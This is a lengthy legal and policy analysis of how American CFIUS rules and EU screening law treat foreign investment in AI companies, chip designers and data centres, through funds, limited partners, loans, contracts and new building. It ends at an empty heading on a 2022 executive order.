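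A fund can be a foreign person even if most of its money is American. For example, a Cayman fund with a London manager and 55 per cent American pension money is not a foreign entity, under the exemption for American-owned bodies in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Foreign entity* (2020), but it is still a foreign person because its British general partner controls it.

Two examples in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Control* show when limited partners control a fund. In both, two limited partners hold 49 per cent each and the general partner holds 2 per cent. If the general partner has sole authority over all important matters, it alone controls the fund. If each limited partner can veto major investments and choose the fund's representatives on company boards, all three partners control it.

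Ten unconnected foreign limited partners with 6 per cent each would not automatically make a fund foreign, but Cleary Gottlieb notes that CFIUS would probably combine the votes of limited partners that belong to the same government.

### The power to protect or remove the manager

A limited partner can gain control of a fund without choosing its investments. In one of Cleary Gottlieb's examples, removing the general partner takes 90 per cent of the limited partners' votes, and a foreign limited partner with 13 per cent can block its removal. In another, dissolving the fund takes 85 per cent, and a foreign limited partner with 18 per cent can prevent it. CFIUS could regard either power as control and treat the fund as a foreign person, even though Americans run it.

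The voting rules can create such a block by accident. Suppose dissolving the fund requires 90 per cent of the votes, the general partner holds 2 per cent of the interests, and a foreign limited partner holds 9.9 per cent. If every interest carries votes, the other partners have 90.1 per cent and can dissolve the fund without the foreign investor. If the general partner's interest carries no votes, the foreign investor's share of the vote rises to 9.9 ÷ 98, or 10.1 per cent, and the other limited partners have only 89.9 per cent.

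An investor's power to block a fund manager's removal can count as control, even if the investor cannot tell the manager what to buy. A manager who would lose the fund without one investor's support has a strong reason to keep that investor happy. A clause stating that no limited partner controls the fund does not change this if the voting rules give one of them that power.

### The exception for limited partners

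Large limited partners often sit on an advisory committee that the general partner consults about conflicts of interest and similar matters. A committee seat resembles a board seat, so a foreign limited partner might fear that it has made a covered investment in every TID US business the fund buys into. Section 800.307 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Specific clarification for investment funds*, removes that risk if the arrangement meets six conditions.

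| Condition | Example of a term that would break it |
|---|---|
| A general partner or equivalent manages the fund exclusively | A limited partner shares the power to choose investments |
| The general partner is not a foreign person | A Gulf investment firm controls the general partner |
| The committee cannot approve, block or control the fund's investments, or the general partner's decisions about companies it has invested in | The committee must approve purchases above $50 million |
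| The foreign limited partner cannot otherwise control the fund, including by dismissing, protecting, selecting or setting the pay of the general partner on its own | It has 13 per cent of the votes and removal takes 90 per cent |
| Committee membership brings no access to material non-public technical information | Committee papers include unpublished chip designs |
| The investment brings none of the rights that define a covered investment | A side letter lets the limited partner send an observer to the company's board |

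The last condition makes the exception narrower than it may appear. A limited partner with technical access, a board role or a part in the company's substantive decisions does not qualify, and one with none of these rights and no committee seat generally does not need the exception. It mainly establishes that an advisory committee seat does not by itself subject an investment to review. The exception applies only to covered investments, so it does not exempt a foreign investor who gains control of an American company through a fund.

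According to the Federal Register, the rule creates no presumption that an investment is reviewable because it fails a condition, and CFIUS would still have to look at the facts. The Treasury also rejected a complaint that the rule disadvantages state-owned funds. The exception is for passive investors in a fund that someone else manages, so a sovereign fund can use it as a limited partner but not as the manager.

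The committee may have more influence than the third condition suggests. Partnership agreements often cap the share of a fund that can go into one company, and the committee can waive the cap. If the cap is 15 per cent and the general partner wants to put 25 per cent into an AI developer, the committee decides whether the developer gets the extra money. Under section 800.307, however, waiving a cap or a conflict of interest does not count as control of the investment, except in "extraordinary circumstances".

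The condition on information, like the test for covered investments, leaves out commercial matters, so the exception would still apply if a committee member learned that a developer must soon sign a large lease.

A special purpose vehicle with a single holding can probably use the exception too. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Investment fund* (2020) defines a fund by reference to American investment-company law and includes entities that fall under certain exemptions from it. The definition does not require several holdings, so a vehicle set up to hold a minority stake in one AI company would often fit. It would still need a non-foreign manager who is independent, so a vehicle whose only investor gives the manager instructions would not qualify.

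### State money and the duty to file

A foreign state's 49 per cent interest in a buyer can trigger a duty to file. If the buyer is a fund run by a general partner, only the state's interest in the general partner counts, under the section of the Code of Federal Regulations titled *Substantial interest*.

A London-managed fund that gets 95 per cent of its money from one Gulf state is a foreign person because its manager is foreign. If the fund buys 30 per cent of the votes in an American power company and takes a board seat, CFIUS can review the purchase. If the state owns no part of the general partner, its interest in the fund counts as zero, and the parties need not file on the ground of state ownership. If the state bought half of the management firm that serves as general partner, the parties would have to file, even if the state supplied only 5 per cent of the fund's money.

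Treasury officials chose this test because the general partner usually makes a fund's day-to-day decisions and because the test gives investors a clear answer. Under it, a government can become a fund's dominant source of money without triggering the filing duty. A filing is more likely to be required when the general partner is a joint venture, because the foreign partner is then part of the general partner itself. The general partner of one of the Alpha Wave vehicles that held Cerebras shares is a joint venture with Abu Dhabi's Lunate.

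The separate filing duty for critical technologies exempts funds that US nationals exclusively manage and ultimately control. According to the Federal Register, a limited partner may have to file because of its own indirect investment even when the fund does not. For example, a foreign limited partner could have to file if a side letter gives it an observer's seat at an advanced chip designer.

### Co-investments, side letters and information

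CFIUS assesses a co-investment separately from the fund. In the $500 million round, the sovereign fund supplied three-quarters of the vehicle's money, but the New York firm manages the vehicle and votes its shares. If the sovereign fund gets no rights in the developer, the analysis is the same as for the main fund. If the sovereign fund can replace the manager or direct the vote, the vehicle becomes a foreign person. If the sovereign fund receives a board observer seat at the developer, it may have made a covered investment even though its position in the main fund is passive.

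The partnership agreement may not include such rights, because the general partner can grant them in a side letter. At the Treasury's 2023 CFIUS conference, officials said they were testing claims that foreign limited partners were passive, in part by requiring parties to disclose side letters. That May, according to Covington's *CFIUS Issues Guidance on Disclosure of Information About Limited Partner Investors* (2023), the Treasury had announced that CFIUS might ask for details of every foreign person directly or indirectly involved in a deal, including limited partners.

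A fund's limited partner may be an American investment vehicle that a foreign company controls. A general partner who checks only the vehicle's nationality may not notice that the foreign company can block the general partner's removal. Cleary Gottlieb advises managers to trace ownership above the investing entity. The penalty for failing to make a required filing can reach the full value of the deal.

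The Treasury Department's *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) proposes collecting some of this information before a deal begins. Participants in the planned fast track would be asked about their limited partners, their frequent co-investors and the members of their funds' advisory committees. They would also be asked how their board representatives pass on information about portfolio companies. HSF Kramer points out that CFIUS would still need to assess co-investors outside the programme, even if another member of the consortium belonged to it.

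### Funds under European rules

The 2026 Regulation contains no exception for limited partners. Its definition of a foreign investor depends on the law under which a fund is organised. A Cayman or Delaware fund is a foreign investor even if a Paris firm runs it and European pension funds supply all its money. A Luxembourg fund is not a foreign investor, but its purchases are foreign investments if a foreign investor controls it directly or indirectly.

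| Fund whose limited partners have no special rights | Buying in the United States | Buying in the EU after 17 January 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Cayman fund, New York manager, mostly Gulf money | Not a foreign person | Foreign investor |
| Cayman fund, London manager, mostly American money | Foreign person | Foreign investor |
| Luxembourg fund, independent Paris manager, mostly Gulf money | Foreign person | Covered only if the Gulf investors control the fund |
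| Luxembourg fund, manager controlled by a New York firm, mostly EU money | Depends on where the manager makes decisions | Very probably a foreign investor's subsidiary |

The third fund is the hardest to classify in the EU. Suppose one Gulf state supplies 90 per cent of the fund's money, and the fund buys a quarter of a French chip designer, with two board seats. The stake would probably give the fund effective participation in the company. French officials could cite the European Union's reference to "significant funding" as a form of government control. Like any state-funded buyer, the fund could answer that this wording governs only notification to other member states. It could also argue that a limited partner without votes or vetoes does not control anything.

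Funding alone probably does not establish foreign control. Funds rely on outside money, so a broader reading that treated funding as control could classify an independent European manager as a foreign subsidiary whenever the manager had one large non-EU backer. If a Gulf state backing the fund could also veto investments or remove the manager, the case for control would be much stronger.

Once a fund's investment is within scope, European authorities can consider more than formal rights. Under Recital 49, they should examine whether an investor could be a conduit for a foreign government, including through personal relationships and political pressure. An authority reviewing the Cayman fund with the New York manager could therefore ask how much the manager depends on its Gulf backers, even if the partnership agreement gives those backers no power.

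Until January 2028, the ruling in *Xella* applies to EU funds as it does to other EU companies, which leaves most of their purchases to national law.

### Prosperity7 and Rain AI

In 2022 Prosperity7, a $1 billion venture capital fund belonging to the investment arm of the Saudi oil company Aramco, was a lead investor in a $25 million funding round for Rain AI. Rain, a Silicon Valley start-up, was designing brain-inspired AI chips that combine memory and processing to move less data. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was an early backer.

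Bloomberg News' *US Compels Saudi Fund to Exit AI Chip Startup Backed by Altman* (2023) reported, citing unnamed sources, that CFIUS had reviewed the investment and told Prosperity7 to unwind it at some point in the preceding year. Prosperity7 sold its shares to Grep VC, a Silicon Valley investment firm. Varghese's *US compels Saudi fund to exit Altman-backed AI chip startup* (2023), published by Reuters, relayed Bloomberg's account and added a Treasury statement declining to discuss particular transactions, so it does not independently confirm the review.

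Neither report gives the size of Prosperity7's stake, describes its rights in Rain, or says whether the parties had filed before the deal. Both say the government forced the sale, but only the President can prohibit a deal, and neither mentions a presidential order. Prosperity7 may have agreed to sell rather than let the case go to the President.

Bloomberg connected the case to American concern about Gulf investors' ties to China. Aramco had invested billions of dollars in China's energy sector, and Saudi Arabia and China had signed a currency-swap agreement worth about $7 billion that November. None of this shows that Rain's technology reached China, and Rain's chips were still at an early stage.

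The case shows that CFIUS can act on a small investment in a young company, but it is little guide to the treatment of passive limited partners, because Prosperity7 was itself the fund and a foreign state company controlled it. If Aramco had instead been a limited partner in a California venture fund that led the same round, with no side letter and no power to block the manager's removal, CFIUS would have struggled to find a foreign person or a covered investment. Rain would still have received the money, but Aramco would have given up any direct say in the company and any direct view of its technology, which is the purpose of the exception.

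### How much AI funding takes this route

Official figures on foreign investment show little about how much AI funding arrives through funds and special purpose vehicles. When the Treasury estimated how many small businesses its 2020 rules would affect, it relied on a government survey of foreign investors who directly acquired at least 10 per cent of a company's votes. The survey counted 832 such businesses in 2018, 576 of them in deals worth less than $50 million. The sovereign fund in the example above supplied $360 million but would not appear in such a survey, because the New York firm holds all the votes.

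There is better evidence that foreign states invest through private funds than of how much they invest. *Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism* (2024), a rule from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, says that foreign states, most notably China and Russia, use investment advisers and private funds to gain access to sensitive technology. It singles out venture capital funds that invest in early-stage companies. This official finding does not distinguish funds in which the foreign state had special rights from those in which it was an ordinary limited partner.

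The Treasury's proposed questionnaire would ask each participant to list every fund it had used to invest in American businesses over the past five years. The answers could show CFIUS how some large investors use funds, but they would be confidential and would come only from frequent filers who volunteered.

### The dispute over passive limited partners

Fund managers and technology companies defend the present approach mainly because they need foreign capital. CTA (2026), an American technology trade association, told the Treasury that its sector "depends heavily on cross-border capital flows" and welcomed efforts to make reviews more predictable. Cleary Gottlieb (2026), which advises foreign investors and American companies, asked for a workable, broadly available fast track. Both were responding to a consultation on speeding up reviews, so they were not defending section 800.307 specifically.

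Their position has a sound practical basis. A venture fund may have dozens of limited partners and invest in dozens of companies, so reviewing every foreign investor in every deal could delay funding until a start-up ran out of cash. The Treasury Department says that CFIUS approved more than 90 per cent of the deals it reviewed over the past five years, about 70 per cent of them in the first phase. CFIUS would probably approve an even higher share of deals involving passive investors, since these investors have fewer rights.

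Swift and Soh (2026) make the critics' case in *Strengthening Transparency, Eligibility, and Jurisdictional Scope in Foreign Investment Reviews*, a comment for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. They argue that foreign adversaries, especially entities linked to China, have repeatedly used layered holding companies, minority investment vehicles and venture funds to hide their ownership. Their closest example is Canyon Bridge, a Delaware firm with offices in Menlo Park, California, which offered $1.3 billion for the chip maker Lattice Semiconductor in 2016. The Chinese state supplied all of its money for the deal. Canyon Bridge at first planned to avoid a review on the ground that it was American, but Lattice and its lawyers persuaded it to file. President Trump blocked the deal in 2017.

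Canyon Bridge was trying to buy a whole company with one government's money, not a passive stake in a diversified fund, and CFIUS had jurisdiction over the deal. But the case still raises a problem for the present rules. The 49-49-2 example suggests that a similar firm would not be foreign if it gave its American general partner sole authority on paper, even if a single state supplied nearly all its money. CFIUS could reply that the definition of control includes "other means", and that a manager with only one client will do what the client wants. It would first have to identify the client, then find evidence that the manager was following the client's wishes.

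CFIUS has power over an American company that a foreign person controls, as the Canyon Bridge case showed, so Swift and Soh go too far when they say that adversaries who structure themselves as American companies can bypass it entirely. The difficulty is detecting that control. Disclosure of ownership, their main remedy, would help with this, but it would do much less about a sovereign fund that openly supplies 60 per cent of the money in a respected New York fund. CFIUS may know who that investor is and still have no power to review its share of a deal.

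Dependence on one backer is the weakest point in the case for the exception. At an annual fee of 2 per cent, the sovereign fund's $600 million commitment brings the New York firm $12 million a year, and the firm will want another commitment when it raises its next fund. It therefore has a reason to listen if the sovereign fund suggests that a developer rent space in a particular data centre. American managers have reputations to protect, and the other limited partners are a check because they would lose money if the firm put one investor's interests ahead of returns. That check is real when a foreign government supplies a tenth of the money but much weaker when it supplies 60 per cent. Canyon Bridge had no other investors to object.

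Funds that get more than half their money from one foreign government could be required to file a short declaration when they buy into a TID US business. This rule would cover these cases without affecting ordinary venture funds. The threshold would have to apply to each special purpose vehicle as well as to the main fund. Otherwise, the government could keep its share of the fund at 49 per cent and supply the rest through co-investments.

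## Influence through contracts, loans and new building

In every structure so far, someone ends up holding shares in an AI company. A foreign government or company can also gain influence without holding shares, by lending to an AI company, selling it computing power, buying most of what it makes, or building the data centre it will need. CFIUS can review very little of this. The EU's 2026 Regulation formally covers more of it but does not require approval for new building.

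### Loans

Under the CFIUS rules in the Federal Register, a foreign loan to an American business is not reviewable by itself, even when the lender takes the company's shares or assets as security. In one official example, a foreign bank makes the borrower promise not to sell or pledge its principal assets, and CFIUS still cannot review the loan.

A loan can become reviewable if it comes with rights that shareholders usually have and lenders usually don't, such as a share of profits or the right to appoint directors. A foreign bank that lends to a TID US business in return for interest, dividends and one of fifteen board seats has made a covered investment. If the bank can appoint most of the board and decide important matters, it has control.

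CFIUS will not accept a filing for an ordinary loan until a default or similar event creates "a significant possibility" that the lender will gain control, or equity with the rights of a covered investment. For example, a foreign fund might lend $2 billion to a company building a data centre in Ohio, with the building and its chips as security. If the main tenant leaves and the company stops repaying the loan, the fund may end up owning the site. CFIUS can review that change of ownership, but the review would take place during a bankruptcy, when other buyers may be scarce.

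The rules are more lenient for lenders that make loans in the ordinary course of business. For these lenders, CFIUS considers whether the lender has arranged for US nationals to run the company. A foreign bank in a lending syndicate avoids review of what it acquires on default if it cannot act without the consent of a majority of the American lenders, or if it has no lead role and the loan documents deny it both control and the rights of a covered investment.

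The hard cases involve covenants, the promises a borrower makes to a lender. The lender in Ohio might require the company to get its consent before signing any large lease. A shareholder with the same veto could have control of the company, but the loan is reviewable only if the veto is "characteristic of an equity investment but not of a typical loan". Lenders on large building projects often want to approve the main contracts, since the rent repays the debt. The lender could therefore defend a right to reject a tenant with poor credit as typical of a loan, but would find it harder to defend a right to choose which AI developer gets the space.

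Unlike non-voting shares, a loan also has a repayment date. The lender therefore has the most influence when the company must refinance soon and few other lenders would take over the debt.

The European Union has no separate rule for loans, but its 2026 Regulation covers "an investment of any kind" that supplies capital and brings effective participation. An ordinary bank loan does not bring such participation, but a ten-year loan with a veto over the business plan might, especially as the recitals list contracts among the sources of influence. The Regulation may therefore cover some loans that CFIUS treats as ordinary finance, though investors will need national guidance to know which.

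### Convertible notes

Start-ups often borrow through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares at a later event, typically the next funding round. The notes usually convert at a discount to the price new investors pay, so nobody knows at signing how much of the company the lender will own.

For example, a foreign fund might lend a model developer $200 million through a convertible note with a 20 per cent discount. If investors in the next round value the developer at $1.6 billion, the note converts into shares at a valuation of $1.28 billion, and the fund gets 200 ÷ (1,280 + 200), or 13.5 per cent of the company. If they value it at $800 million, the fund gets 200 ÷ (640 + 200), or 23.8 per cent. Both figures leave out the shares sold to new investors in the round.

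CFIUS may disregard rights that depend on a distant conversion outside the investor's control, as it may with convertible shares, but it still counts any rights the note gives immediately. If the developer is a TID US business and the fund gets an observer's seat at signing, CFIUS can review the arrangement even if the fund owns no shares. If the note gives no immediate rights, CFIUS can wait and review the conversion, which the regulation treats as a separate transaction. By then the developer may have spent the money and depend on the fund for more, so a refusal would harm it far more than one at the start.

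### Supply, cloud and purchase contracts

In the regulation's examples on contracts, CFIUS cannot review a long-term contract under which a foreign company buys an American manufacturer's entire annual production of armoured personnel carriers. It also cannot review a licence that lets the foreign company manufacture with the American company's technology. CFIUS can review the deal if the foreign company takes over the production sites, staff, technology and customer lists, because it has then bought a business.

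By the same reasoning, a foreign state company could buy every processor an American chip designer makes next year without a CFIUS review. For this reason, CFIUS could not review G42's orders from Cerebras, regardless of its power over G42's shares in the company. A foreign-owned cloud company can likewise supply all of an American developer's computing power without a review.

A long lease is reviewable when the tenant makes "substantially all business decisions" about the leased business, as if it were the owner. A foreign cloud company that rents a hall in Virginia and fills it with its own servers does not meet this test, because the landlord still runs its own business. A company that took over the landlord's whole operation for thirty years, including its staff and customers, probably would. In another example, a foreign company runs an American toll road under a 99-year concession.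 This is not a reviewable transaction, because the American owner keeps the safety and security functions, monitors the operator and can end the agreement if the operator breaks its terms. A data-centre owner might use similar terms to keep a lease outside review.

Even a small shareholding can give an investor control if a contract adds power over important matters. Without the shares, the same contractual rights would normally fall outside CFIUS's jurisdiction.

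Large AI deals often combine shares with cloud contracts. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The developers had committed to spend much of the money they received on their partners' cloud services, and the partners had gained varying rights to consultation, control and sensitive information. All three investors were American, so CFIUS had no role, but a foreign cloud company could offer similar terms. It could also offer the cloud contract without buying shares, and would still have the influence that comes from supplying computing power.

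There are good reasons to exempt ordinary contracts from screening. American companies sign far more contracts with foreign suppliers and customers than a committee that handles a few hundred filings a year could review. A contract also protects the weaker party, since a supplier that cuts off a developer halfway through a five-year agreement can expect a lawsuit. The supplier has the most leverage at renewal, or when the contract lets it choose which customers get scarce capacity. A developer may then accept terms it dislikes if it would need eighteen months to find comparable computing power, but has little reason to if it could move its work elsewhere in a month.

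In the EU, a supplier's leverage from its commercial relationship with a developer can help show effective participation, but only if the supplier has also made an investment. A cloud contract alone makes no capital available to the developer, so the 2026 Regulation does not cover it, even if the developer could not survive without it.

Advance payments are harder to classify. A foreign customer that pays a European data-centre company €500 million now for three years of computing has financed the company, as a lender would. An authority could classify the payment as capital, while the company could argue that it is the price of a service. Under the American rules, the payment would probably fall outside review either way, because CFIUS treats "a similar financing arrangement" like a loan.

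### New building in the United States

A greenfield investment creates a new business or facility instead of buying an existing one. CFIUS can review a transaction for foreign control only if there is a US business to acquire, and the regulation's examples show how this limit applies in situations that matter to data-centre investors.

| What the foreign investor does | Can CFIUS review it as a purchase of a US business? |
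|---|---|
| Founds a subsidiary, builds a plant, hires staff and buys technology | No |
| Buys an empty warehouse | No |
| Buys the warehouse with its staff, customer list, equipment and software | Yes |
| Gains possible control of a start-up that has already hired staff and rented an office | Yes |
| Puts money and managers into a 50–50 venture to which an American partner adds only land and equipment | No |
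| Joins the same venture, but the partner also adds intellectual property and other assets that together form a business | Yes, if the investor could control it |

A foreign state fund could therefore finance half of a new American AI campus, with a landowner contributing the site and some equipment, and face no review on this ground, because it would be acquiring no existing business. If its partner were a data-centre operator that moved its staff and customer contracts into the venture, CFIUS could review the deal. Once the campus is operating, it is a US business, so CFIUS could review a later sale of control to another foreign investor, but still not the original fund's role in founding it.

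CFIUS can still review some new projects because of their location. The Federal Register's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Transactions by Foreign Persons Involving Real Estate* (2020) covers cases where a foreign person buys, leases or receives a concession over certain land. The land must be in a covered port or airport, or within a set distance of a listed military site, which is one mile for some sites and up to 100 miles for others. Filing is voluntary. According to the Congressional Research Service, only seven of the 140 declarations in 2025 involved real estate.

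The land rules have already stopped one computing project. In 2024 President Biden ordered MineOne, a company with majority Chinese ownership, to sell land within a mile of an air force base in Wyoming. MineOne was using the land to mine cryptocurrency, which, like AI, needs many specialised computers and a lot of electricity. The government would have found it much harder to act against the same machines in a part of the state that the rules don't list.

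The list of sites has also been too narrow. In 2022 the Treasury decided that CFIUS had no power over a Chinese company's purchase of land near an air force base in North Dakota, because the base was not on the list. The Treasury has since added more bases.

### What became of the 2025 proposal

On 21 February 2025, President Trump issued the America First Investment Policy, a memorandum that called for wider CFIUS powers over greenfield investments and promised a faster route for investors from allied countries. Taft's *Allies and Adversaries* notes that the memorandum created no immediate legal obligations.

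The President cannot add new building to CFIUS's powers without Congress. *CFIUS After “America First Investment Policy”*, an article in Louisiana State University's law review, describes the committee as "a creature of statute" whose jurisdiction Congress has set. In April 2025, Senator Bernie Moreno introduced a bill to add this power. According to congress.wiki's *PROTECT Act of 2025* (2025), the bill would have CFIUS review both new projects and investments in existing sites from "foreign countries of concern", and would require a short declaration for each. The Senate referred the bill to the banking committee on the day he introduced it, and it had gone no further by the end of the year.

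Congress has widened the CFIUS rules on land near sensitive sites. The defence act that the President signed in December 2025 lets the committee publish a broader list of these sites, according to Duffy, Ostrau and colleagues in *NDAA Expands US Trade, Technology, and Security Regulations in 2026*. The list may include intelligence and energy installations, such as the national laboratories, as well as military ones. Each CFIUS member agency must review its sites every year, and the committee may change the distances that count as close. A data centre beside a national laboratory could therefore become reviewable because of its location rather than its computing.

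Later proposals have also focused on land. ArentFox Schiff's *CFIUS Expansion Bill Targets Foreign Adversary Purchases of US Agricultural Land* describes a House bill that would require declarations for certain high-risk land deals and presume that those deals raise a security concern. The House passed a farm bill with some similar aims in April 2026. Dechert's 2026 review still describes the greenfield power as something officials are to consider under the memorandum. In late August, the Congressional Research Service still reported complaints that Chinese investments in new operations may fall outside CFIUS's powers.

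The traditional defence of this gap is that a new plant adds capacity without taking anything away, since its builder gains no existing secrets or customers. This argument applies well to a car factory but less well to a large AI campus, which may use up a grid connection that another company was waiting for and may become the only place where a developer can train its largest models. The developer becomes dependent only after the campus is built, when there is no longer a foreign purchase to review. Moreno's bill would only partly fix this, because it targets countries of concern and would probably not cover a project backed by a friendly Gulf state.

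### The AI campus near Paris

In February 2025, France and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a one-gigawatt AI campus in France, with €30 billion to €50 billion of investment. In May, four partners announced a joint venture to build it near Paris: MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company whose founding partners are G42 and the sovereign fund Mubadala; Bpifrance, the French state's investment bank; Mistral, a French model developer; and Nvidia, the American chip designer. They planned to reach 1.4 gigawatts, with construction starting in the second half of 2026 and the first operations in 2028.

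MGX would need prior approval to buy a large share of an existing campus after January 2028 if France considered the campus critical. The 2026 Regulation also covers greenfield investments, such as building a new campus, but Article 4(17) exempts them from the approval requirement. France may choose to screen them under its own law. Its current rules apply when a foreign investor takes over a French company or part of its business, or crosses a shareholding threshold. A company that the investor helps to found does not fit easily into any of these categories.

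The exemption also affects whether other member states are told about a project like this one. The duty to notify them of government-controlled investments applies only where Article 4(15) requires approval, so France would not automatically have to notify them, even if it accepted that Abu Dhabi controls MGX. It would have to do so if it screened the project and thought another country's security might suffer, or if it opened an in-depth investigation and the project had certain EU links.

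Other governments can still comment on an investment within 15 months of its completion. France could reply in writing that the project falls outside its screening law. The new Regulation does not apply to any phase that the partners complete by 17 January 2028, but a later extension could count as a new greenfield investment.

The French state has a safeguard that doesn't depend on screening, because Bpifrance, a state bank, is one of the partners. Bpifrance may see the accounts and vote on major decisions, which is more than a screening authority can usually do. The strength of this safeguard depends on the shareholders' agreement and on Bpifrance keeping its stake. If MGX bought out Bpifrance after January 2028, the purchase would not be a greenfield investment, and France could require approval by designating the campus as critical.

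Nvidia, like MGX, is a foreign investor under EU law, and it designs the chips on which the campus will probably depend. In an ordinary share purchase, an authority could consider that leverage as a supplier when assessing Nvidia's influence over the venture. But because Nvidia is a founder of a new venture, it benefits from the same exemption as MGX.

### Export licences

Export controls can reach a foreign-owned data centre through its chips, even if nobody buys a share. They apply when a controlled item moves, depending on where it is going and who will receive or use it. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the American rule of November 2026 adds restrictions on chips for data centres in more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, including China. The rule also requires new licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia,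 Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk of diversion.

Chip exporters, foreign chip factories and data centres must check their customers for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the embargoed countries. This check helps against layered structures because it applies at sale or rental, whether or not anyone has filed an investment for review. It also covers the compute contracts that investment screening misses.

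But the rule targets certain countries, and neither France nor the Emirates is on the embargo list or among the five. Export licences also do little about foreign ownership inside the United States, since a foreign fund does not export anything merely by buying part of an American data centre. And a licence office cannot easily deal with a supplier that favours one customer over another if both may lawfully use the chips.

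### Rules on data and foreign suppliers

The Justice Department's Data Security Program, which took effect in April 2025, limits access to large sets of sensitive American data by people and companies linked to six countries of concern: China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. Its thresholds are far below the one million people in the CFIUS data test. For health or financial data, the program covers records on more than 10,000 Americans.

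The programme covers several kinds of relationship besides share purchases. WilmerHale advises data-centre developers to check whether vendor, employment and investment arrangements could give covered persons access to the data. If so, the developer must meet federal security requirements, and the programme bans some dealings outright, such as selling the data. A Chinese-owned maintenance contractor could therefore come under the programme without facing CFIUS review. The programme would not normally cover an Emirati fund with no ownership link to the six countries. It protects only data, so it cannot stop a landlord from withholding computing power.

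Under separate rules on the information and communications supply chain, the Commerce Department can prohibit or set conditions on the use of hardware, software or services from companies that a foreign adversary owns, controls or directs, if they pose an undue risk to the United States. In 2024 it used this power to ban sales of antivirus software by the Russian company Kaspersky. It could plausibly do the same to a Chinese-made data-centre cooling system that the manufacturer can operate remotely. The rules do not apply to suppliers from friendly countries, or to an investor who supplies only money.

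American outbound investment rules govern US money going abroad, so they are no substitute for screening foreign investment. The Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) would prohibit some American investments in foreign technology companies and require investors to report others.

### Merger control

Competition authorities can review a partnership that combines shares with contracts, but normally only if it changes who controls the company. The best-known test of this in AI is the examination of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI by the United Kingdom's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019 and supplied most of its computing power. The CMA began its examination in December 2023, shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and then took him back.

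British law recognises three levels of control, and a move from one to the next can count as a merger. The lowest is "material influence" over a company's policy. The next is de facto control, where an investor effectively determines that policy without owning a majority. In March 2025 the CMA concluded that it had no new merger to investigate between Microsoft and OpenAI. It found that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since moved up to de facto control, partly because OpenAI had come to depend less on Microsoft for computing.

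The CMA found that Microsoft had gained influence in 2019 but could not act on it, because British law generally gives the authority four months after a merger becomes public, and that period had passed before the inquiry began. A partner can avoid review in the same way if its influence grows through successive contracts without reaching the next level of control. EU merger law has a higher threshold, decisive influence, and usually applies only to companies with large turnovers, which young AI companies lack. Both systems are designed to protect competition, so a foreign government with no rival business could pass easily even when it poses a security risk.

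### Foreign subsidies

The EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which has applied since 2023, lets the European Commission examine whether money from a non-EU government distorts the single market. Companies must notify the Commission of a merger or takeover if the target has EU turnover of at least €500 million and the companies involved received more than €50 million from non-EU governments over the previous three years. The Commission decides these cases itself, unlike in investment screening, and can prohibit a deal.

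The Commission used the law to set conditions on a purchase by the Emirati state oil company ADNOC. In 2024, ADNOC agreed to buy Covestro, a German chemicals maker, for about €14.7 billion including debt. The Commission was concerned about an unlimited state guarantee for ADNOC and a planned €1.17 billion capital injection into Covestro. It approved the purchase in November 2025 after ADNOC agreed to change its articles of association so that ordinary Emirati insolvency law would apply, which removed the unlimited guarantee. Covestro also agreed to share certain sustainability patents with other companies.

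Those conditions reduced ADNOC's advantage as a bidder, but Abu Dhabi still became Covestro's owner. The law does not directly address a foreign state that pays a fair price and later uses its position for political ends. A newly founded campus has no turnover, so it would not normally meet the notification threshold. The Commission can open an inquiry on its own initiative, including into new building, but it would have to find a subsidy that distorts competition. If MGX contributed capital on the same terms as its private partners, it would have a strong defence.

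### The proposed Industrial Accelerator Act

The Industrial Accelerator Act, which the European Commission proposed in March 2026, comes closest to regulating new factories directly. As drafted, it would put conditions on foreign investments of more than €100 million in batteries, electric vehicles, solar technology and critical raw materials. These conditions would apply when the investor's home country has more than 40 per cent of the world's manufacturing capacity in that industry, which in practice mostly means China. An investor might have to accept a European partner, share technology or hire mainly European workers.

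The proposal would not cover the Paris campus, because data centres are not on the list and the Emirates do not dominate the listed industries. It could affect AI indirectly if a Chinese company builds a factory for the batteries that back up data centres. The conditions are mainly meant to bring skills and jobs to Europe, so a foreign owner could meet them and still decide which data centres get batteries first.

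## Whether separate holdings can be considered together

The hypothetical government described earlier owns 10 per cent of a data-centre company in Virginia, 8 per cent of a chip designer, 20 per cent of a nearby power plant and some non-voting shares in a model developer. An official who saw all four stakes might worry about the combination even if none looked dangerous alone.

American and European law both allow an authority to use an investor's other holdings as evidence when it judges a new purchase, but neither gives any authority power over the holdings as a group. An authority therefore cannot order the sale of an old stake because of a new one, or review several small stakes together when it could not review any of them alone.

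### Congress and "any one type"

The U.S. Congress wrote in the *Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018* (FIRRMA) that CFIUS may consider the effect on security when a foreign government or private investor builds up control over, or makes a series of recent deals in, "any one type" of critical technology, critical material, critical infrastructure or energy asset.

This language is weak because it appears in a "sense of Congress", which expresses an opinion and creates no legal duty, and because it uses "may" where a binding rule would use "shall".

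The words "any one type" are a bigger problem for AI. Three purchases of power stations form a pattern in one type of energy asset, but purchases of a power station, a chip designer and a data centre form no pattern on a natural reading, because each is a different type. Yet a developer that depends on all three might be more vulnerable to their common owner than to an owner of three power stations. The wording doesn't forbid CFIUS from considering a mixed portfolio, but it doesn't encourage officials to look for one.

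### The 2022 executive order

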